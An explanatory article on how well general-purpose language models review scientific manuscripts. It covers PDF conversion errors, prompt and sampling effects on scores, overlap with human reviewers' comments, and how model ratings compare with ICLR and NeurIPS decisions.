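# Direct LLM paper reviewing: what a general-purpose model can and cannot assess from the manuscript alone

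## What the model receives and which claims a manuscript can settle

Peer review is the check that journals and conferences place before publication. An editor sends a submitted paper to a few researchers who work on similar questions. Each of them reads it and fills in a form: a summary, the paper's strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, and a score or recommendation. The authors usually get to reply, and then an editor (at a conference, an "area chair") decides. The work has outgrown the supply of people willing to do it. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its submissions and reviews, received 19,814 papers for its 2026 meeting. They called for about 80,000 reports, according to Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*

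A general-purpose large language model can write such a report too. These models, which run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. The user uploads the paper, pastes in the reviewer's form and soon has a document that looks like a review. Researchers began testing these reviews soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys the work from 2023 and 2024.

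The tests differ in what they let the model see and do. In a manuscript-only review, the model receives the paper and instructions, with no web search, no way to run code and no other files. In a tool-assisted review, the model can also search the web, run code or open supplementary files. A single-prompt review comes from one request, without separate stages or self-correction. Files other than the manuscript can be a large part of a submission. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, of which 83% came with supplementary material and 74% with source code.

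### From a PDF to a score

A PDF file records where each mark goes on the page, but it seldom records which line is a heading, where a column ends, or which number sits above a fraction bar. Software has to convert the file before a model can use it. It can extract the characters as plain text, or it can turn each page into an image for a multimodal model, which accepts both images and text.

Some services give the model both the extracted text of a PDF and an image of each page. Anthropic's *PDF support*, a guide for developers who use the Claude models, describes such a system. It also describes a text-only mode on Amazon's cloud service, which one interface uses unless the developer turns on citations. In that mode, the model doesn't receive the charts or layout, and a three-page PDF comes to about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), compared with about 7,000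 with page images. Someone who uploads a paper may not know which mode was used.

Equations suffer most from conversion to text because their meaning depends on position. Losing a superscript turns 10⁻³ into 10-3, and a fraction can become two numbers in a row. In *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs*, Horn and Keuper (2025) ran 21 conversion tools on 100 synthetic pages containing about 2,000 formulas from Wikipedia, and had a language model grade each result from 0 to 10. The multimodal model Qwen3-VL had the highest average score, 9.76. PyPDF, a free library that copies the file's text layer, scored 7.69. GROBID, which supplied most of the text in a well-known collection of scientific papers, came last at 5.70. The synthetic pages differ somewhat from real manuscripts, but even the tools near the top occasionally garbled a formula.

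Tables have a similar weakness, because a number means little without its row and column. *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (2025) scores tools on how well they find the tables in a paper, where 1 means a tool found every table and nothing else. Judged by the text of the tables, Docling scored 0.96 on one standard collection and 0.70 on papers from the preprint server arXiv, while the popular library PyMuPDF scored 0.30 and 0.13. A text-only input keeps a figure's caption but not the figure, and models have described figures they never received. The system that the AAAI-26 conference ran on its submissions supplies both the PDF and a converted text, as Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, but its users still complained of misread equations and tables.

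Conversion errors can cause a review to miss real faults or report false ones. For example, a garbled table may hide a contradiction in the paper or introduce one that the original does not contain.

Next, the reviewer's form becomes the prompt, the written instruction sent with the paper. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, built theirs from the standard reviewing instructions of large AI conferences. It asks for strengths, weaknesses and suggestions, along with marks from 1 to 4 on soundness, significance, evidence and clarity, a confidence mark from 1 to 5, and an overall rating from 1 to 10 with each step defined. To test how much the wording mattered, they shortened the prompt in stages and ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 126 papers each time. The effects they were studying appeared with every version, but the average rating rose from 4.3 with the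 full form to 4.7 with the shortest, crossing the acceptance threshold they had set at 4.5.

Some review forms influence scores more strongly. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which reports that review templates strongly influence model scores, reproduces an instruction to give no score of 7 or more before the authors' reply unless the paper is exceptionally original. A model that follows this instruction loses most of the top of its scale before it reads the paper. Scores therefore depend on both the model and the form, so comparing two models that had different forms is risky.

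Then the model generates the review, one token at a time. At each step it assigns every possible next token *i* a number *zᵢ*, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

The model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. *T* is the "temperature", a setting that flattens the probabilities when high and sharpens them when low. The model draws the score in the same way as any other token. Suppose that at *T* = 1 the probabilities are 55% for a 6, 35% for a 5 and 10% for a 7. Two runs will then print different scores about 56% of the time, even if every word before the score is the same. At *T* = 0.3, the setting Alharbi used, the probabilities become roughly 82%, 18% and almost nothing, and two runs still differ about three times in ten. In practice the words before the score differ as well. If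 the model happens to write down a serious weakness early in a run, that weakness is part of the text it uses to generate the rating.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured how much ratings vary between runs by having six models review ten papers ten times each. The overall rating of a single paper had a standard deviation of 0.48 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 0.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.75 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, on a ten-point scale where a single point can separate acceptance from rejection.

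*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) reports lower consistency between runs. GPT-4o-mini scored all 11,513 rated ICLR 2025 submissions three times with the same prompt. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between papers, was 0.417. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and received only titles and abstracts, so this figure should not be applied to current models that receive the full text. A simple remedy is to run the review several times and average the scores, as Alharbi did with three runs. Averaging reduces random variation but does not correct an error that the model makes every time.

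### What the model already knows

In a manuscript-only review, the model is given only the manuscript, but it also draws on what it learned in training about the field's methods, its standard datasets and thousands of earlier papers. A reviewer without such knowledge could do little more than proofread. The model's training data ends at a date called the training cutoff, so it has no information about a rival method that appeared a month later unless the manuscript mentions it.

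The opposite problem is contamination. A model that has already seen the paper, its reviews or its later reception may repeat a verdict from memory, so the test would measure recall instead of judgement. Researchers guard against this by choosing recent papers, but some are stricter than others. Alharbi used ICLR 2026 submissions because the deadline, September 2025, fell after the cutoff of both models tested. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used papers from the same conference and required a cutoff before 2026, so that no model could know which papers ICLR had accepted. That requirement alone does not ensure that the models had never seen the manuscripts, since the submissions were public by the autumn of 2025.

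The public PDF of an accepted ICLR paper is the final version, which the authors revised after reading their reviews. A model that receives this file may be right not to mention a flaw that the reviewers raised, because the revision may have fixed it. Alharbi searched the Internet Archive for the versions that the human reviewers of accepted papers had read, and found only 16. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by including only papers whose pre-review versions were publicly available.

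### Five kinds of claim

What a reader can establish from the manuscript depends on the claim. For example, one hypothetical paper describes a method that makes a chatbot produce text faster by storing and reusing intermediate results.

| Kind of claim | In the invented paper | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between parts of the paper | The abstract gives a speed-up of 2.5, the results table 2.25 | The manuscript |
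| Derivations and statistics | Accuracy rises from 80.6% to 81.0% on 1,000 questions, with p < 0.01 | The manuscript and some calculation |
| Adequacy of the design | Tests with one user at a time show that the method suits busy servers | The manuscript and knowledge of the field |
| Novelty and correct citation | No earlier method shares stored results between layers of the model | Other papers |
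| Whether the work was done and gave those results | The old method took 90 milliseconds per token, the new one 40 | Logs, code, or a new run |

The speed-up is easy to check because the timings in the table give 90 divided by 40, or 2.25, which matches the table's speed-up but not the abstract's. The pair of numbers comes from Alharbi, who made this change as one of 145 planted errors, which are mistakes inserted into a paper to test whether a reviewer reports them. Others reverse a trend, strengthen a claim beyond the results, or say a figure shows the opposite of what it does.

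A model may fail to settle a question even when the manuscript contains the answer. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch and Hou, 2025) collected 384 inconsistencies between text, figures, tables and equations that human reviewers had flagged in real papers, and turned them into multiple-choice questions. Twenty-one models from 2025, including GPT-5, scored between 27.8% and 53.9%. Newer models may well do better, but the result shows how hard even consistency checks can be when some of the evidence is in an image.

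The accuracy claim takes more work to check. Both methods answered the same 1,000 questions, one getting 806 right and the other 810. The p-value is smallest if exactly four answers changed, all from wrong to right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go in the same direction with probability 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125. If more answers changed and some got worse, the p-value would be higher. So p < 0.01 is impossible under a standard paired test, and a careful reader can prove this from the printed numbers. A reader can also check a mathematical derivation, as long as the proof is in the paper and its equations survived the conversion. If the proof is in a supplementary file, a manuscript-only reviewer can only note that it is missing.

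Assessing the design requires judgement. According to the manuscript, the authors timed the method with one user at a time. Whether this supports a conclusion about busy servers depends on how servers behave under load and on what specialists accept as a fair test. A model may well have learned both in training, but it has no access to what the authors left out. If they tuned their own method for weeks, ran the old one with its default settings, and didn't mention this in the paper, a reviewer could ask about tuning but couldn't find the answer in the manuscript.

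A manuscript is weak evidence of its own novelty because its authors describe the earlier work and have an interest in being first. To check novelty, a reviewer has to search for competing methods and read the cited papers to see whether they contain what the authors attribute to them. A model without web search can rely only on what it learned before its training cutoff, and it can produce references that do not exist. Some experiments give the model even less information. Alharbi deleted the reference lists to hide the authors' identity from the models, so those reviews could not be expected to catch a wrong citation.

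A manuscript can't confirm the timings themselves. It would look the same whether the authors ran the benchmark once and got 40 milliseconds, ran it ten times and kept the best result, or never ran it. An author who makes up the 40 and then divides correctly will pass a check of the arithmetic. The manuscript can sometimes refute a reported measurement. For example, an accuracy of 80.65% in a single pass over 1,000 questions would mean 806.5 correct answers. To confirm a measurement, a reviewer needs the logs or has to run the code on similar hardware.

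Human reviewers who read only the paper share this last limit, because they did not see the benchmark being run either. In practice they share some of the other limits too, since Kim and colleagues note that reviewers short of time often skip inspecting code and cross-checking against the literature. But a suspicious person can search the web, download the code or ask a colleague, and knows about last month's preprints. A model given only the manuscript has none of these advantages, though it will go through the arithmetic on the fortieth page at the same pace as on the first.

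### How researchers grade a review

There is no definitive measure of a paper's quality, so researchers most often evaluate model reviews by how closely they agree with human reviewers' comments or scores. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of agreement on scores: a similar average, a similar score for each paper and a similar ranking. For example, if human reviewers give three papers 3, 5 and 7, a model that gives them 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2 ranks them in the same order, but its average is 2.1 points too high. Scores of 7, 5 and 3 would match the human average but reverse the ranking.

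Studies in this literature often use two measures of ordering, rank correlation and AUC. Rank correlation measures how closely two reviewers agree on the order of the same papers, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). AUC is the chance that a random accepted paper scores higher than a random rejected one, with ties counted as half; guessing gives 0.5. Neither measures how high or low the scores are overall. In a sample of 232 papers, Huang and Zhou found a respectable rank correlation of 0.42 between direct model ratings and human scores. Yet of the papers that human reviewers scored below the usual cut-off, the model scored only 4.3% below it.

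Planted errors avoid the need for human opinion, because the researcher knows what is wrong and where. The researcher measures the detection rate, the share of planted errors that a review correctly identifies. This measure is fair only if the paper still contains the evidence against the error, so Alharbi left the contradicting passage or figure in place after each edit. False alarms must also be counted, since a review that objected to every sentence would catch every error. The method favours claims that are easy to falsify on paper, such as numbers, over faults that take expertise to plant, such as a subtly unsuitable experiment. One alternative is to use faults that occurred naturally. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) gives multimodal models complete PDFs with mismatches between figure and text that human reviewers had documented.

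Experts rate a review one item at a time, where an item is a single criticism of one aspect of a paper. Kim and colleagues asked scientists from the matching subfield whether each item was correct and, if so, whether it was significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they also asked whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. This method comes closest to measuring what makes a review good, but it takes a lot of expert time. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 items, or between nine and ten minutes per item.

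Authors' opinions are easier to collect, and conferences gather them by survey, as Biswas and colleagues did at AAAI-26. Authors know their paper better than anyone, but they have a stake in the verdict and may find a comment helpful even when it is wrong.

Because grading reviews by hand takes time, many studies use an AI judge, a language model that rates reviews or decides whether a review found an error. This works fairly well for narrow questions with an answer key. Alharbi rechecked 63 of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with 92.1% of them. There is more reason to doubt AI ratings of general quality. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) examined 29 such measures and concluded that many partly reward polished wording, which language models readily produce.

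### How noisy human verdicts are

Agreement with humans is still the most widely used measure, but two experiments at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, show how much human decisions vary. In 2014 the programme chairs sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, neither of which saw the other's reviews. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the outcome for the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. The first committee accepted 43 papers in total and the second 44, so each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

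*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees split on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, compared with 49.5% in 2014. Two committees that each accepted a random 22.7% of papers would split on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of them, and each would reject 77.3% of the other's choices. Both actual rates were about a third lower. The 23.0% slightly understates the disagreement, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those papers, the committees split on 26.6%.

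In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) uses the public scores of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20 to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over the years. The estimate was too low when tested against the 2021 experiment, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

To find the source of the noise, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into a part that all reviewers of the paper share, a part for how strict the reviewer is in general, and a remainder for that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. With strictness removed, the shared and personal parts contributed about equally to the variance (1.28 and 1.27). They point out that reviewers judge papers on subjective criteria such as novelty as well as on more objective ones such as rigour. Even co-authors, who know their papers best, disagreed about a third of the time when they ranked their joint papers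 at NeurIPS 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues report. This noise does not affect the 2.25 in the invented paper, because two competent reviewers who both checked it would have to agree.

Noise of this size limits how closely a model's scores can match reviewers' scores. Huang and Zhou estimate that the average score of an ICLR 2025 paper, from about four reviewers, has a reliability of 0.663. Even a perfect judge of the papers' underlying quality could then expect a correlation with those averages of only √0.663, or about 0.81, so a model that reaches 0.4 is about halfway to that maximum.

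*APRES* (2026) imitated the NeurIPS design by running the same model twice as two committees, and the model's decisions were more consistent than those of the human committees. But two runs of one model share the same training and therefore the same blind spots, whereas two human committees have different ones. Cortes and Lawrence had already pointed out that agreement doesn't imply accuracy, since two committees that accepted papers by their number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong.

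## Comments compared with human comments: GPT-4 in 2023 and later models

*Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was the first large comparison of a model's criticisms with those of human reviewers. It used GPT-4, which could then handle 8,192 tokens of input and output together. Software extracted the text of each PDF and gave the model the first 6,500 tokens, made up of the title, abstract, captions and as much of the main text as fitted. That was enough for an average ICLR paper (5,841 tokens) but only about half of an average paper from the *Nature* journals (12,444). GPT-4 received no figures. From this text alone and a single prompt, it wrote an outline review covering the paper's significance and novelty, reasons to accept, reasons to reject, and suggestions.

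The human comments came from 8,745 reviews of 3,096 papers in 15 Nature-family journals and about 6,500 reviews of 1,709 ICLR submissions from 2022 and 2023. All the journal papers had been accepted, while the ICLR sample includes rejected and withdrawn submissions. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so contamination is unlikely to explain the results. But the journal papers came from the publisher's website, so GPT-4 probably received versions revised after review.

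GPT-4 also did the matching. It first turned every review, human or model, into a list of separate criticisms. It then paired criticisms that made the same point across two lists for the same paper and rated each pair's similarity from 5 to 10. The researchers kept pairs rated 7 or higher. They checked 12,035 possible pairs by hand and found that the method had identified 87.8% of the true matches, but 22.3% of the matches it reported were wrong.

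Their main measure is the hit rate. For two lists of criticisms A and B,

hit rate = |A ∩ B| / |A|,

which is the share of the criticisms in A that also appear in B. To compare two humans fairly, the researchers cut the first person's list to the length of GPT-4's.

| Hit rate | Nature-family journals | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 against one human reviewer | 30.85% | 39.23% |
| One human reviewer against another | 28.58% | 35.25% |
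| GPT-4 against all of the paper's reviewers together | 57.55% | 77.18% |
| GPT-4's review of a different paper against one human reviewer | 0.43% | 3.91% |

The last row checks for generic comments by swapping GPT-4's reviews between papers. If its comments had fit any paper, the swap would have changed the overlap little. Overlap was higher for weaker papers, both between GPT-4 and human reviewers and between pairs of human reviewers. For GPT-4, it was 47.09% on rejected ICLR papers and 30.63% on accepted papers chosen for talks.

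GPT-4's points were often ones that a reviewer had also made, but it left out most of what the reviewers wrote. The rates above are shares of GPT-4's points, and the shares of reviewers' points that it also made are much lower. A criticism that only one Nature-family reviewer raised had an 11.39% chance of appearing in GPT-4's review, and one that three or more raised had a 31.67% chance. At ICLR, the figures were 15.39% and 39.33%.

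### What a match can show

Suppose a human reviewer and a model both review the invented paper about faster text generation.

| Human reviewer | Model |
|---|---|
| H1. The abstract gives a speed-up of 2.5, the table 2.25 | M1. All timings are for one user at a time |
| H2. The tests have only one user at a time | M2. The authors should test more language models |
| H3. An earlier method already shares results between layers | M3. The paper does not say how many questions the accuracy test had |
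| H4. How much memory does the method need? | M4. A rise from 806 to 810 correct answers cannot give p < 0.01 |
| H5. Try the method on other language models | |
| H6. The method section is hard to follow | |

M1 matches H2, and M2 matches H5. The hit rate is 2/4 (50%) as a share of the model's comments and 2/6 (33%) as a share of the human's. The Jaccard index, which divides the two shared points by all eight distinct points, is 25%. Liang and colleagues also tried this index, with similar results.

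M1 and H2 identify a real gap in the evidence. M2 and H5 ask for more models, a request that could be made of almost any paper of this kind. Among the unmatched comments, M3 is wrong, because the paper gives the number as 1,000, while M4 is a valid point that the human reviewers missed. Overlap counts both as unmatched, so replacing M4 with a second mistake would not change any of the figures. Overlap also doesn't show that the model missed H1, the easiest fault on the list to prove.

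Swapping reviews between papers does not fully rule out generic comments. "Test more language models" and "test more hospitals" are the same advice applied to different subjects, but a matcher that requires the same specific concern would not pair them. The control therefore shows that GPT-4's comments fit the paper's subject, but not how closely GPT-4 had to read the paper to produce them.

Someone has to check the unmatched comments to find out whether they are useful. Liang and colleagues took a step towards this by surveying 308 researchers in AI and computational biology who had received GPT-4's feedback on their own papers. Of these, 57.4% found the feedback helpful or very helpful, and 65.3% thought it raised, at least to some extent, points that human reviewers had overlooked or underplayed. While 82.4% found it more useful than at least some human reviewers, this includes the 41.9%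 of respondents who found it less useful than many. The participants were volunteers, and they gave their impressions of the feedback rather than judging each comment.

In *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024), experts assessed each sentence of the reviews that GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude Opus wrote of 20 papers. They marked 13.97% of the sentences as deficient, meaning wrong, unsupported or unhelpful, compared with 6.27% in a larger set of human reviews. The models' most common fault was asking for work outside the paper's scope. Human reviewers more often misunderstood the paper or overlooked something in it.

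More recent models seem to be more accurate. For *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Guo had GPT-6.1 Sol check the weaknesses that two versions of Claude Opus listed for 30 ICLR 2027 submissions. It found that the papers supported 87% of the points from Opus 4.6 and contradicted 8%, and that they supported 83% of the points from Opus 5.5 and contradicted 5%. Opus 4.6 listed a median of 12 weaknesses per paper and Opus 5.5 listed 27, so a typical review from either contained roughly one false statement. However, a model did the checking, and a true weakness may still be too small to matter.

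Some studies don't check whether the model's extra comments are correct. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 recovered most of the human comments on 20 computer-architecture submissions and added between 4 and 54 others per paper. The study labels these extra comments false alarms because they matched no human concern, a rule that would also make M4 a false alarm.

### GPT-5, Qwen and Llama on original submissions

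Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, came closest to repeating the 2023 test, and they obtained the versions that reviewers had read. Their sample of 50 ICLR 2026 submissions and 31 *Nature Communications* papers is much smaller. They gave GPT-5 and two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Scout, the text and up to five figures, without web search. For ICLR, the models filled in the review form one field at a time and could see their earlier answers. For the journal, they wrote a report in one pass.

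This study measures coverage, the share of all the weaknesses raised by a paper's human reviewers that a given review also raises. GPT-5 covered 52% at ICLR and 33% at *Nature Communications*. A single human reviewer, compared with the others on the same paper, covered 27% and 14%. But the median GPT-5 review contained 36 concerns, and the median human review contained 11. Fichtl and colleagues therefore also limited every review to the number of weaknesses that an average human reviewer of that paper raised, averaging over all possible selections. GPT-5 then covered about as much as the humans, so its advantage came from listing more concerns.

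GPT-5 was more likely to cover the human reviewers' important concerns than their minor ones. It covered 46% of the concerns classed as essential, 34% of those classed as recommended and 12% of those classed as minor. GPT-5.5 assigned these classes from the wording of the reviews without reading the papers, so "essential" means only that the reviewer presented the concern as essential.

The three models wrote very different reviews of the ICLR papers:

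| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL | Llama 4 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 3,447 | 2,579 | 1,893 | 454 |
| Granularity score (lower means more detailed) | 60.7 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 68.4 |
| References to numbered figures, tables, sections and equations, per review | 113.0 | 28.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Reviews with stock praise such as "highly recommend" | 32% | 42% | 94% | 23% |

GPT-5 referred to sections, figures or tables about 33 times per thousand words and the human reviewers about 3 times, so review length does not explain the gap. Part of it comes from the prompt, which told the models to cite these parts of the paper, and the count misses human shorthand such as "Fig. 3". Results from one model are weak evidence about another, even one from the same year. Llama 4 had the same instruction as GPT-5 and almost never followed it. It also relied on criticisms that would apply to nearly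 any machine-learning paper, such as a request for more analysis of hyperparameters (the settings of a training run). One of its journal reviews ended with 64 short sentences of praise in a row.

### Which subjects each side raises

Liang and colleagues also sorted the comments on 500 ICLR papers into 11 subjects. GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research 7.27 times as often as the human reviewers did, and asked for experiments on more datasets 2.19 times as often. Human reviewers commented on novelty 10.69 times as often as GPT-4. They were also 6.71 times as likely to ask for ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to measure its contribution. Unlike a request for another dataset, a request for an ablation requires some idea of which part of the method might be producing the results.

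*Beyond Imitation* reports that human reviewers still criticise novelty more heavily than the models it studied, which include GPT-5.1. This is unsurprising, since the evidence for judging novelty is in other papers rather than the manuscript.

The requests for experiments in model reviews have changed since 2023. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, gave 300 ICLR 2026 papers to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with one prompt and no web search. They grouped the weaknesses listed in the human and model reviews into 14 themes by similarity of meaning. Complaints about missing or weak comparisons with baselines, the existing methods that a new one should beat, were especially common in the model reviews. Human reviewers more often objected that there was too little information about computing cost. The study shows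 each theme's share of the weaknesses only in a chart and doesn't test the differences statistically.

The difference over cost may also have a simpler explanation. The PDFs showed the conference's decisions until the researchers removed them, so the accepted papers were probably final versions, and their authors may already have added cost figures.

The emphasis on baselines may be new. *PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted the most frequent terms in human reviews and in reviews by the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. "Theoretical" was the most frequent term for all three models, and "baseline" was in the top 15 only for humans. Word counts are a crude guide, since a reviewer can ask for a comparison without using the word "baseline".

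Human reviewers also comment more on clarity. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers and found that nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity. They paid more attention to whether a paper gives enough detail for someone to repeat the work. In the data of Fichtl and colleagues, 56% of human reviewers' specific requests were for clarification or rewriting and 36% were for new experiments or analyses. For GPT-5, the figures were 33% and 61%. Models also praise clarity less often. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared 9,000 human and 9,000 model-written reviews from ICLR 2026 and found that the model-written reviews were 32% less likely to name clarity as a strength.

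*Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) sorted the weaknesses raised in reviews of 11,560 ICLR 2025 submissions into those about ideas, contribution or significance and those about facts and procedures. The first group made up 45.1% of the weaknesses raised by human reviewers and 37.9% of those raised by Gemma 3, a fairly small open model. On a subset of 600 papers, a prompt that stressed the importance of the problem and the fit between claims and evidence raised the model's share only from 37.7% to 40.6%. A score for how elaborately each weakness was argued rose from 1.77 to 2.96, compared with 1.58 for human reviewers, so the prompt mostly made the comments sound more expert. Gemma also did the labelling, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate.

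### What has changed since GPT-4

The difference between the 39% of 2023 and the 52% of 2026 does not show progress, because the first is a share of the model's comments and the second is a share of the humans' comments. Overlap figures also depend on which model does the matching. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) had four models measure the overlap between reviewers on the same 510 sets of reviews, and their averages ranged from 10.9% to 14.8%. Comparing models with humans is safer within one study, and the results of such comparisons have been fairly stable. Comment for comment, GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2026 matched human reviewers about as often as the reviewers matched each other.

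The clearest changes are in how much the models read and write. GPT-4 read at most 6,500 tokens. The newest models can process a long appendix, and they find many of their criticisms there. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) examined papers with long appendices and found that 62% of the weaknesses listed by four current GPT and Claude models drew at least partly on the appendix. The share was under 30% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for human reviewers of ICLR 2021 to 2024. The current models almost never criticised the opening pages, where authors explain why their problem matters. Comments on an appendix can still be correct, and some may identify a fatal error. But an author may receive two dozen accurate comments about details and none about whether the research question was worth studying.

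The human reviews have changed as well. Ghosh and colleagues found that the appendix share in posted ICLR reviews rose to 27.6% for the 2027 conference, and they suspect that reviewers are using the new models. By Gusev's measure, the overlap between two reviewers of the same ICLR paper rose from 12.0% to 21.3% in one year. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped more than unflagged pairs. A high overlap between a new model's comments and the ICLR 2027 reviews would therefore partly reflect agreement between models.

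## Scores given to submissions at the ICLR conference

A review form also asks for a number. Besides the level of a reviewer's ratings (how kind or harsh they are on average) and their order (how they rank the papers), their spread matters too. If strong and weak papers get nearly the same rating, the ratings hardly tell them apart. Here are three invented reviewers rating five invented papers:

| | Average human score | Adds three points | Gives every paper a 7 | Right average, wrong order |
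|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Paper 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Paper 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Paper 4 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Paper 5 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Average rating | 4.2 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| Rank correlation with human scores | | 1 | undefined | −0.2 |
| Average distance from human scores | | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The reviewer who adds three points is furthest from the human scores but is the only useful one. A conference with room for two papers would accept papers 4 and 5, as it would using the human scores, and anyone who knows about the three extra points can subtract them. When every paper gets a seven, no adjustment can recover a ranking. Changing every score to four would reduce the average distance from the human scores to 1.4, the lowest of all, but the conference would still have to choose papers at random.

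A conference that accepts a roughly fixed share of its submissions mainly needs scores that rank the papers correctly. An author who asks a chatbot whether a draft is ready also needs the score itself to be accurate, because there are no other papers to rank the draft against.

The average level of the scores is the easiest of the three to change. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* used DeepSeek-V3.2 to rate the extracted text of 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions under ten prompts. With the plain review form, the model's ratings averaged 1.46 points above the human ones. Adding guidance for area chairs, including an instruction to choose the lower rating when undecided, cut the gap to 0.20 points but barely changed the rank correlation with human scores, which went from 0.377 to 0.387. Another prompt supplied past score patterns and told the model to form a rating and then usually subtract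 about a point. This brought the average within 0.05 points of the human one, but the rank correlation fell to 0.321.

However, a single correction does not work for every field. After the researchers rescaled four models' ratings to match the overall human average and spread, all four still scored learning theory papers 0.36 to 0.62 points too low.

A reviewer can come close to human scores just by staying near the middle of the range. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared ratings of 504 ICLR 2026 papers with each paper's average human score, leaving out one human reviewer for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed by 11.8% of the scale and the left-out human by 16.5%. Giving every paper the same rating might do as well as Claude did. In the smaller ICLR 2026 sample of Fichtl and colleagues, papers' average human scores have a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, so a reviewer who gave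 every paper a 4.3 would miss by only about one point. Claude's ratings did carry some information about which papers were better, since they predicted ICLR's decisions with an AUC of 0.71.

### Predicting acceptance, 2024 to 2026

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and then reviews them. Its developers tested the reviewer on 500 ICLR 2022 papers. GPT-4o received an example review, went through five rounds of self-correction, and produced five reviews, which the system combined. With the acceptance threshold set at a score of 6, the system agreed with ICLR's decision on 70% of the papers.

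That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because ICLR had rejected most of the sample. The smaller GPT-4o-mini, without an adjusted threshold, was right on 65% of the papers even though it rejected 94% of those that ICLR had accepted. The reported figures imply that ICLR accepted about 37% of the sample, so rejecting every paper would have been right about 63% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of ICLR's accepted papers that the model also accepts and the share of ICLR's rejected papers that the model also rejects. On this measure, random guessing gives 50%, while GPT-4o reached 65% and GPT-4o-mini 53%.

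A later version of the reviewer uses o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports its balanced accuracy as 69%, compared with 66% for humans. The human figure comes from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment and measures how well one committee's decisions matched the other's. The model's figure measures agreement with ICLR decisions, so the two figures come from different conferences, with different papers and acceptance rates.

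The model may also have seen ICLR's decisions in training, since they are public. According to The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*, the 69% applies to papers from 2017 to 2024, and the figure fell to 66% on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, so any help from memory was small.

### Ratings that hardly vary

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, January 2026) compared human reviews with reviews that GPT-4o generated without human involvement. The main ICLR sample had 540 papers from 2025, and the prompt did not ask the model to be lenient or harsh. Almost all of GPT-4o's ratings fell between 6 and 7, regardless of how a human reviewer had rated the paper. The study did not use the newer GPT-5 because its training data probably included the original reviews.

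GPT-4o's nearly constant rating of about 6.5 is further above the human scores on papers that humans rated lower, which can look like favouritism towards AI writing. Its ratings were 1.62 points above the human ones on ordinary papers and 2.25 points above on papers with signs of AI-written text, but human reviewers had given the second group lower scores. Among papers that ICLR had accepted, the excess was about 0.7 points for both groups.

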